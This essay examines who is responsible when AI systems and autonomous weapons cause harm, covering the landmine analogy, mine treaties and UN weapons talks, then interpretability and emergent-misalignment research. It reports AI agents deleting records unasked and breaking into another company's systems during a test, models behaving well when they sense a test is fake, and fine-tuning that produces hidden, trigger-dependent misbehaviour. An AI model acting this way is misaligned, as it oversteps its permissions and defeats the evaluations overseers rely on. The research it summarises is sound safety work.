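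Porter traces responsibility to the people who delegated the task, including the manager who put the robot to work and the people who designed and approved it for that work. She thinks Tom's injury is attributable to them, meaning it is fair to assess their conduct in light of it. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify the risk. Helping frail people stand up seems a good enough purpose, so the injury may be attributable to several people without any of them deserving blame.

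Matthias could object that these people still lacked control and knowledge. Porter accepts this but treats delegation as an exception to both conditions. We seem to make such exceptions in ordinary life. If you agree to look after a neighbour's dog and ask a friend to do it instead, you owe your neighbour an explanation if the dog escapes. The comparison with machines isn't exact, though, because your friend can also be to blame, and Porter thinks today's machines can't be.

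In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead asked how to design systems so that gaps in responsibility don't arise. They argued that an autonomous system should be under "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons, for example by slowing down near a school because children may run into the road. And at least one person involved in designing or using it has to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. A system can meet both conditions without anyone steering it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies the idea to self-driving cars.

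A company that releases a system nobody there understands well enough fails the second condition, but it also chose to create the gap. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports the argument that choosing to deploy a system without understanding or controlling it is enough to make someone responsible.

### Is there a gap, and does it matter?

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard argues that the debate over responsibility gaps rests on a confusion. If people can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, he says, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, there is nobody they ought to blame, so nothing is missing. The second inference seems hasty. If a taxi company replaces its drivers with software and injured pedestrians then have nobody to hold responsible, they have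 lost something, even if no guilty person has escaped blame.

Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Johannes Himmelreich disputed a premise of that argument in 2019, replying that the commanders who deploy these weapons do have control over whether they inflict unwarranted harm.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they matter. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports his point that legal sanctions can aim to prevent future harm, even if nobody deserves to suffer, and still satisfy the public's desire for justice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that a programmer may be able to fix a fault even if nobody is a candidate for punishment, and that people can hold a funeral to honour a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. Champagne,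 in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that a gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. But this objection is mostly about the word "gap", and Königs could use a different one.

A better reason to worry about gaps in responsibility is that they can leave no one with an incentive to fix faults. A company that pays nothing when its product injures people may decide that a repair isn't worth the cost. Bryson's presumption is meant to solve this problem.

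*Find the Gap* questions the two conditions, arguing that people often lack full knowledge and control of their own actions too. It suggests holding the people behind AI systems responsible so that they act better in future. This would keep developers under pressure to improve, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone had wronged Tom.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that many people are responsible for harm from AI, rather than none. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the child's parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and is sorry. Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Developers and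 users often meet both requirements. Matthias could accept this and still say that nobody is to blame when the robot dog hurts the child, but the manufacturer would have to answer to the child's parents.

### Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The barriers are:

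- many hands, when so many people contribute to a system that nobody in particular seems to be at fault;
- bugs, when people treat software errors as inevitable, and so as nobody's fault;
- the computer as scapegoat, when people blame the machine and look no further;
- ownership without liability, when companies claim every right over their software but refuse to answer for the damage it does.

In the problem of "many hands", several people may be to blame, and the difficulty of working out how much blame each deserves can look like a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers hadn't fitted lights that could have warned the captain. Coeckelbergh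 adds the problem of "many things", in which one firm's faulty sensor may mislead another firm's software.

Opacity makes the computer a more convenient scapegoat. A company that says its agent decided to delete a file may be unable to explain that decision, but it can still explain why the agent had permission to delete files.

It makes sense to divide responsibility according to what each party could know and change. Suppose a clinic receptionist asks an AI agent to tidy the calendar, and it deletes the records of past visits. The developer could have measured how often the agent deletes things without being asked. The clinic, as the deployer, gave the agent permission to delete records and chose not to keep backups. The receptionist, as the user, made an ordinary request. If the developer knew that this happens in one run in 1,000 and did not warn the clinic, it bears much of the responsibility.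 If it warned the clinic and the clinic took no precautions, the clinic bears more. The receptionist bears little or none, unless she ignored a clear warning on the screen.

Matthias's account of manuals supports this division. A manual for a learning machine can't list everything the machine will do, but it can include the machine's failure rate in tests and identify dangerous permissions. A deployer that accepts the machine on those terms knowingly takes on a risk.

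But more than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol has written software that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the car's owner, has bought tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither fault would have caused alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. A court can divide the damages between them, but each still owes the victims a full explanation.

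Users bear more responsibility when they try to make a system misbehave. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, then shut it down after conversations with users led it to post racist and misogynistic comments. Coeckelbergh cites an analysis that mainly blames the designers, the developers and those who decided to release Tay, but says it isn't entirely clear to him why the users would be much less responsible. It seems fair to blame the users who provoked Tay. But Microsoft could have foreseen that people on Twitter would do this, so the users' actions don't excuse the company.

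Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, has warned that blame can fall on someone with very little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was shut. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water, and many people blamed the accident on their mistakes.

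A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how difficult it can be to assign responsibility. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and prosecutors charged her but not Uber. She bears some responsibility because her job was to watch the road, but Uber designed that job, and people find it hard to stay attentive when they almost never have to intervene.

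Elish's account also counts against one of the replies to Matthias. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says that when a self-driving car hits someone, the occupant is the most obvious culprit, though others may be responsible too. But an occupant usually can't find out much about how the car performed in tests or change how it drives, so lack of knowledge and control excuses the occupant much more than it excuses the manufacturer, if it excuses the manufacturer at all.

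Matthias later considered making machines responsible in a purely legal sense, and proposed five criteria for this in *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009). Bryson's objection about shell companies applies to any such proposal unless people with something to lose are answerable for the machine. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, along with rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

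### Whether machines must do only what people tell them

Bryson's conclusion depends on people having made the system on purpose and decided to use it, not on the claim that machines do only what humans specify. Both conditions still hold when the system does something nobody specified. The driver with epilepsy didn't choose to have a seizure, and Porter designed her account of delegation to cover harms that nobody foresaw.

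Developers also know that they can't foresee everything their machines will do, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance after an accident. OpenAI, for example, has said publicly that it doesn't design its models' specific behaviours, so it couldn't claim it didn't know that a model might do something unplanned. A developer in this position can still argue that it tested the model thoroughly, limited what the model could do, warned its customers and had a good reason to release it.

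If all of that is true, and nobody could have expected harm of that kind or scale, then Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame. The developer would still owe the injured people an explanation and, where strict liability applies, perhaps compensation.

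## The landmine analogy

People who think humans stay responsible for AI systems sometimes compare the systems to landmines. A mine has no intent, and nobody chooses its victim at the moment it explodes, but we still blame the people who laid it. An AI system can also cause harm that nobody chose at the time, and on this view it has no more intent than a mine. Proponents conclude that we should blame whoever deployed the system, and that the ethics of AI is about when and how people deploy it.

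In Asia Times, Zena Assaad, who lectures in engineering at the Australian National University, asks why people debate an "accountability gap" for AI in war but not for landmines or unguided missiles, which no human oversees in the deadliest part of their operation. She says nobody asks whether the landmine was at fault. She thinks people make decisions, and so have responsibilities, at every stage from planning and design to maintenance, not only at deployment.

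Tetradian's 2015 blog post *Landmines on legs* imagines a mine that can walk and is just intelligent enough to make its own way to a target. It compares releasing such a weapon to firing a gun without bothering to aim. It also holds that responsibility for a mine continues after the war, until someone makes it safe.

The comparison can support blaming the people who use a machine, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses it to argue for restricting what anyone may build. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Many states banned anti-personnel mines because their effects were so hard to control, and he thinks states should ban some autonomous weapons for the same reason.

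The analogy also leaves out that people lay mines to hurt someone. Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who says that this intention gives weapons "a special legal and moral burden" that self-driving cars don't have. If a soldier mines a footpath and a passer-by dies, we blame him largely because he meant to hurt whoever came along. The clinic whose AI agent deleted old records meant no harm, so we have to ask whether the clinic was careless.

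### Mines, missiles and AI agents

Comparing a simple tripwire mine with a homing missile and an AI agent helps show which features of a mine the analogy depends on.

| | Tripwire mine | Homing missile | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Anyone who catches the wire | A person who picks a target and fires | A user's request, then whatever the agent reads |
| Does it select among targets? | No | No, it follows the target the person picked | It selects its own steps, and often what they affect |
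| Does it move? | No | Yes | Not physically, but it can act on any computer it can reach |
| How predictable is it? | It explodes when someone catches the wire, but nobody knows who or when | It usually hits the target or misses, though decoys can mislead it | Developers can estimate how often it will fail, but often not how |
| How long does it stay dangerous? | Often for decades | Seconds or minutes, unless it fails to explode | As long as someone keeps running it |
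| Who can recall it? | Nobody can do so remotely | Usually nobody | Whoever controls its computers or its access, if they notice in time |

A weapon can move without selecting a target, as the missile does, so the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can navigate or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen. An anti-tank mine that ignores cars does select its targets, even though it stays in place.

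A loitering munition, a drone that flies around until it finds something to attack, can do both. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a 2021 report by a UN panel on fighting in Libya, which mentions the Kargu-2 drone and describes a "fire, forget and find" capability. The panel said people had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to their operator. But it also wrote that drones "remotely engaged" their targets, so the passage doesn't establish that any drone picked a victim without human help.

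An AI agent is more like a loitering munition than a mine, because it selects what to act on. It differs from both because a company running an agent on its own servers can usually stop it. This gives the company more responsibility than the analogy suggests. A soldier who laid a mine years ago can't stop it from hurting someone now, but a company that sees its agent deleting files and doesn't intervene has made a second bad choice, after the choice to deploy it.

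That advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy and run it. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) raises a similar worry about autonomous weapons. When a war ends, it may be impossible to switch off an autonomous submarine hidden in the high seas, and the submarine could stay much readier for combat than an old mine.

### Does a tripwire mine select anything?

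Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, denies that a tripwire mine has any autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. It is either on or off, and it can't tell a soldier from a farmer. If he is right, a mine looks like a poor model for a machine that makes choices.

The ICRC still calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, because a sensor triggers them and the user doesn't know whom they will hit. The ICRC and Sauer disagree mostly about what "select" means. For the ICRC, a weapon selects if it responds to anything that fits a general profile, even one as crude as a certain weight. Sauer thinks a weapon has to be able to pass over some potential targets and attack others.

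A defender of the analogy can accept Sauer's point. If a tripwire mine selects nothing and has no intent, and we still hold people responsible for the deaths it causes, then responsibility doesn't require a machine with intent or a human who chose the victim. The mine is the clearest example because the less a machine does, the more obvious it is that people are responsible.

The landmine analogy is a good reply to the claim that nobody can be responsible for a death nobody chose. But it proves less about AI, because a soldier who lays a tripwire mine knows the whole rule it follows, which is to explode when someone catches the wire. He can specify everything it will do and foresee that it will hurt whoever comes along. The analogy therefore doesn't show who is responsible when a machine follows a rule that nobody wrote.

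Sauer's own example, the PARM, is a better one. It is a German anti-tank mine that uses 1980s technology. Soldiers stretch a thin optical fibre across a road, and the mine measures how much a passing vehicle squeezes the fibre. A car can cross safely, but a tank makes the mine fire a warhead from the roadside. A heavy lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might also set it off. The soldiers may not have thought of the pebble, but an engineer could explain why the mine fired.

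Sauer then imagines a new version of the mine with a camera, heat and sound sensors, and a machine-learning model. It fires only if a vehicle looks and sounds like a Russian T-72 tank and weighs about the same. Nobody has written out its rule for recognising a T-72. Sauer still thinks the new mine would give people more control than the old one, because it would hit fewer of the wrong vehicles and its operator could switch it off remotely. So the effects of a partly opaque mine might be easier to foresee than those of a mine that engineers fully understand.

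However, the soldiers would have to rely on test results. Sauer asks whether one false alarm in a million would be safe enough, or whether it should be one in ten million. Suppose an army puts 1,000 of these mines beside roads for 30 days, and 100 civilian vehicles pass each mine every day:

civilian vehicles passing a mine: 1,000 × 100 × 30 = 3,000,000

expected attacks on them at 1 in 1,000,000: 3

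expected attacks on them at 1 in 10,000,000: 0.3

The soldiers can't check either rate. If the manufacturer promises one in a million and the true rate is one in 100,000, we should expect 30 attacks on civilians instead of 3. If the manufacturer skipped the tests that would have shown this, it deserves most of the blame for the 27 extra attacks. Even good tests may not predict the rate in the field, since an enemy could learn to fool the sensors. When a mine depends on a learned rule, the people who trained and tested the rule know more about it than the soldier who lays the mine, so they bear more of the responsibility.

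### What mine law forbids

If the ethics of mines were entirely about laying them, we might expect the law to cover only that. One treaty comes close. In 1996, states tightened the 1980 protocol on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The resulting Amended Protocol II requires armies to record where they lay mines. They must also fence, mark and guard areas with anti-personnel mines, unless the mines destroy themselves.

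At least 90% of self-destructing mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an army lays 10,000 of them, these limits allow up to 1,000 to remain intact after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. Soldiers can put up a fence, but they can't add a self-destruct mechanism in the field. Designers therefore have to build mines that meet these limits, even though the rules are about how mines are used.

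The 1997 Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, goes much further. Article 1 forbids members to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. A member state that makes new mines and stores them has broken the treaty, even if nobody ever lays them.

A defender of the analogy could say that perhaps governments ban the production of mines only to stop people laying them, just as they ban plates for printing fake banknotes to stop people spending fake money. That may be right, but it implies that controlling use isn't always enough. If a weapon harms civilians almost wherever people use it, asking its users to be careful won't solve the problem.

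The treaty's definition is more of a problem for the analogy. It covers mines designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not similar devices that a soldier sets off himself while watching the road. With the banned weapon, nobody chooses the victim at the moment it explodes. The analogy is meant to show that we can still blame people despite this. The states that joined the treaty saw it as a reason not to have the weapon at all. These views can both be right, since people can be fully responsible for using something that nobody should have made.

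Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all next to or near Russia, withdrew from the mine ban treaty in 2025 and 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they cited the security situation in their region. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine, which is still a member, has tried to suspend the treaty during its war with Russia and has been making and using mines. Three countries, including Lebanon, joined over the same period, and the treaty now binds 162 states.

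The governments that left are in effect betting that mines can be justified if the threat is serious enough and armies use them well, so the ethics again depend on how mines are deployed. But Polish officials have also talked about exporting mines to allies, and a country has much less say over where a mine is laid after selling it.

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, the latest annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) notes that this is the highest total since 2020. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* lists 1,955 people killed, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties, and half of those civilians were children.

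These figures can't measure the harm the withdrawals will cause. Myanmar (1,891 casualties) and Syria (1,602) account for just over half the total, and neither has ever belonged to the treaty.

Syria shows a weakness in the idea that we can blame whoever laid the mine. Casualties there rose by more than half as people went home after the fall of the Assad government at the end of 2024. A farmer who steps on a mine may never find out who laid it, and that person may have served a government that no longer exists. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) suggests learning from the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which dealt with mines from the two countries' war of 1998–2000. The commission decided claims between the two states, so it could consider compensation without identifying the soldier who laid a mine.

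### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets. He thought a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, and they couldn't have predicted this particular choice. The commander sent it out but didn't control what it attacked. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer, so nobody can fairly be held responsible.

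Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to a tripwire mine, because the mine makes no choices after a soldier lays it. So the fact that we have always known whom to blame for mines isn't enough to answer his argument.

A better reply from Leveringhaus is that commanders knowingly expose civilians to the risk that the weapon will do something unforeseen. He also doubts that killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for it. Some philosophers think permissibility depends instead on whether the target has become liable to attack by posing an unjust threat.

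Miller (2025) agrees that politicians and commanders are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable. Miller adds that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology.

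These replies work well when commanders are reckless but less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose a navy tests an autonomous submarine thoroughly and sends it to a remote area, where it sinks a refugee boat that nobody knew was there. Sparrow could say that nobody is to blame for those deaths. But the same could be true if a sailor torpedoed a refugee boat that everyone reasonably believed was a warship. If that possibility doesn't make torpedoes wrong, Sparrow needs another reason to object to the submarine. He might say that such cases would be much more common with autonomous weapons, but then his objection depends on how well the weapons work.

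Even if someone is to blame, victims may get no redress. Asaro points out that the US military could sue the supplier of a faulty weapon, but a person wrongly attacked by it would have no real legal recourse. He also thinks commanders feel less responsible as weapons become harder to predict. Governments can still pay compensation. Leveringhaus notes that the United States paid the families of Afghan civilians killed by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, although he had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command.

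### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The ICRC bases its case for new rules on commanders' duty to make sure that attacks are lawful, not on Sparrow's argument. Commanders who use an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, so they have to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. They can't do this if they don't understand how the weapon will behave. The ICRC thinks that weapons this opaque may already be illegal, particularly if they keep learning after activation.

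The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on their targets and on where, when, for how long and on what scale armies use them. The ban proposed in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers developing as well as using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is almost the same as the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

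An essay from the Hoover Institution gives another reason to look at development. People have the most control over an autonomous weapon while deciding whether to build it and doing the early research, and the least when it is in use. Investigators who look only at the moment of use will often miss who was responsible. The essay recommends tracing faults back as air crash investigators do, to whoever trained the pilot or made the part.

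States discussed these proposals in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and the ICRC wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty next. The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to those negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

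Most governments wanted more than this. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the Convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

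Supporters of a mine ban faced the same problem in 1996, and they negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside this forum. Sauer doubts a similar ban would work here, because a mine is a particular kind of object, whereas autonomy is a feature many weapons can have. He would prefer a binding rule that people must be able to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, take back control of it and trace responsibility for the outcome.

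### Harm before deployment

A mine in a warehouse can explode and kill a worker, but it can't injure people elsewhere. An AI agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. The developer usually has to let the agent use a web browser or hacking tools to find out what it will do with them, and the agent can then affect any computer it manages to reach. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. An account of AI ethics that considered only how customers deploy AI would leave out cases like this.

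If OpenAI deployed the agents itself by running the test, as someone might answer, then developers also deploy agents when they run them in training. The claim that ethics lies in deployment would then cover much of development too, and developers could no longer use that claim to argue that they only build the technology and that their customers are responsible for the rest.

An artillery range is a better comparison than a minefield for harm during testing. If a manufacturer tests a gun and a shell lands in a village, we blame the manufacturer, even though no army has bought the gun. The manufacturer can calculate how far a shell could travel and choose a longer range. But a developer testing a new agent may not know how far it can get, and finding out is often the purpose of the test.

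## Experiments on trained models

Researchers can record what happens inside a model while it answers a question, and can change its internal state partway through to see whether the answer changes. These experiments show how opaque the model still is. To test whether models do only what people specify, researchers train a model on chosen data and look for behaviour that nobody chose.

### Tracing a computation

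In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its neurons, the units that do many of the calculations, are hard to interpret because each usually does several unrelated jobs. So the researchers trained a "replacement model" that imitates these calculations with 30 million units called features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, a program calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The researchers then discarded the small contributions, grouped related features by hand and drew a diagram of what remained.

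The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing or adding features in the original and checking whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

In one test, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or worked it out by way of Texas, and the diagram showed both routes. A test could refute such a diagram. Suppose the diagram attributes 4 of the 5 points for "Austin" to the Texas features and 1 to a direct route from "Dallas". Blocking the Texas features should then leave 1 point. If it left 4, the diagram would be wrong about the route, even if the replacement model gave the right answer. In the actual tests, the model named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. When they replaced the Texas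 features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Although the model had learned by predicting the next word, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line, and it wrote a line that led to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, though no programmer had written this planning procedure.

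Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on their own judgement of which accounts were satisfying, and even the successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly. It also copies, without explaining, the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. Some of the tests are weaker than they look because the method holds part of the model fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects, so the researchers give the most weight to changes in the final answer.

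These gaps matter to a developer who wants to rule out a hidden goal. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and uses a method that would find it 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing:

chance of a hidden goal = (0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

The developer's estimate falls only from 10% to about 7.7%. With a method that caught 90% of hidden goals, it would fall to about 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that finding no problem with their method would give only very modest reason to think a model is safe.

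### Words a model is ready to say

At each layer of calculation, a language model's current state is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a state disposes the model to say. It measures how a small change in the state would alter the model's final state, from which the model picks its words:

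J = average of (change in final state ÷ small change in current state)

The average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on later words as well as the next one. Averaging separates a general disposition from an effect that occurs in a single context. For example, nudging the state in direction A might change the score for "spider" by 2, 1, 3 and 2 points in four prompts, while nudging it in direction B might change the score by 9, −4, −3 and −2. The averages are 2 and 0. Direction B has the largest effect in any one prompt, but only direction A generally makes the model more likely to say "spider".

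Researchers can apply the lens to a particular state to get a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. When they suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

In some safety tests, the words on the list included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show malicious behaviour that it hadn't shown before. So a model may behave well in a test partly because it has picked up signs that the situation isn't real. A developer who sees only its answers could think it safer than it is.

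The lens misses most of the model's features, as well as concepts that the model can't express in a single token, which is a word or part of a word. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. The words it lists are also easy to overinterpret. If "panic" appears, the model's internal state tends to make it output "panic", but that doesn't show that the model feels panic. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

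They compare these representations to a "global workspace", a term from a theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. They acknowledge that a language model lacks several features of the workspace the theory describes in the brain. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces invited responses, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache say they discussed the work with one of the researchers while the report was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it can't replace another laboratory repeating the experiments.

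If a model reasons silently by means of things it might say, then changing what it would say should change what it does. A test of this prediction provides the best evidence for the comparison. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations mostly undid the improvement. In this case, people wanted the effect that training had beyond its examples.

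### Insecure code

In research reported in February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied computer code with security holes and didn't mention them. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the model then gave disturbing answers to harmless questions about other subjects around 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The retrained models suggested sleeping pills to users who said they were bored, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", where "misalignment" means behaviour contrary to what developers or users want.

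*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) says the rate reached about 50% in some newer, more capable models.

Betley and colleagues varied the training data to find out what caused the effect. It disappeared when they paired the same requests with secure code, so further training on code wasn't enough to produce it. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Evans took this to suggest that "intention matters, not just the code". However, he is referring to the intention that the training examples suggest, since secretly supplying insecure code looks malicious and giving it to a teacher who asked for it doesn't. The result doesn't show that the model acquired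 an intention.

The researchers tested whether the training had simply removed the model's safeguards by comparing it with a "jailbroken" model, one altered to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet it gave worse answers to several other kinds of question. The amount of data also mattered, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

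The researchers chose the data and the training procedure, but they didn't write the answers about enslaving humans, and they found the effect by chance. Before publication, they asked other AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results highly surprising. The experiment is good evidence against the specification claim if "specify" means foresee or want, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that human choices determined the result.

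Training a model to do something bad does not specify all the bad things it then does, though a sceptic could say that the researchers simply got what they trained for. "Something bad" is too vague to count as a specification. A landlord who tells a plumber to skip a safety check hasn't asked him to poison the tenants. In Science Media Centre New Zealand's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute points out that training on secure code or other harmless data practically never has this effect, so it will rarely arise by accident, which is reassuring for careful developers.

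Researchers do not yet fully understand the mechanism, according to Dorothea Kolossa, an engineer at the Technical University of Berlin. Röttger thinks the most plausible explanation is that some internal features influence misbehaviour in many contexts, so strengthening them for code strengthens them elsewhere. These features might arise because forums where people share insecure code also contain discussions of other crimes.

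The effect also depends on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen2.5, a family of models with public weights. Training only a small set of added weights produced strong misalignment in a model with 32 billion weights but hardly any in two smaller models. When the researchers retrained all the weights of a model of that size, the rate of misalignment stayed at or below 1.8%, even when they prompted the model to answer in prose. A developer couldn't have predicted from the training data alone which of these results would occur.

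### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, returned to the version in which users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. They reworded the test questions to resemble those requests, for example by saying that the answer was for a class. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

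The researchers also mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code used for training, or trained on such conversations afterwards. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt told them to format the answer as Python code.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers when prompts resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
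| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The secure-code result matters most because it shows that the odd wording doesn't cause misaligned answers by itself. The experiment with a legitimate purpose is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because a good reason for the request reduces the effect but, in at least one model, also partly hides it.

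The trigger can be an ordinary subject. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

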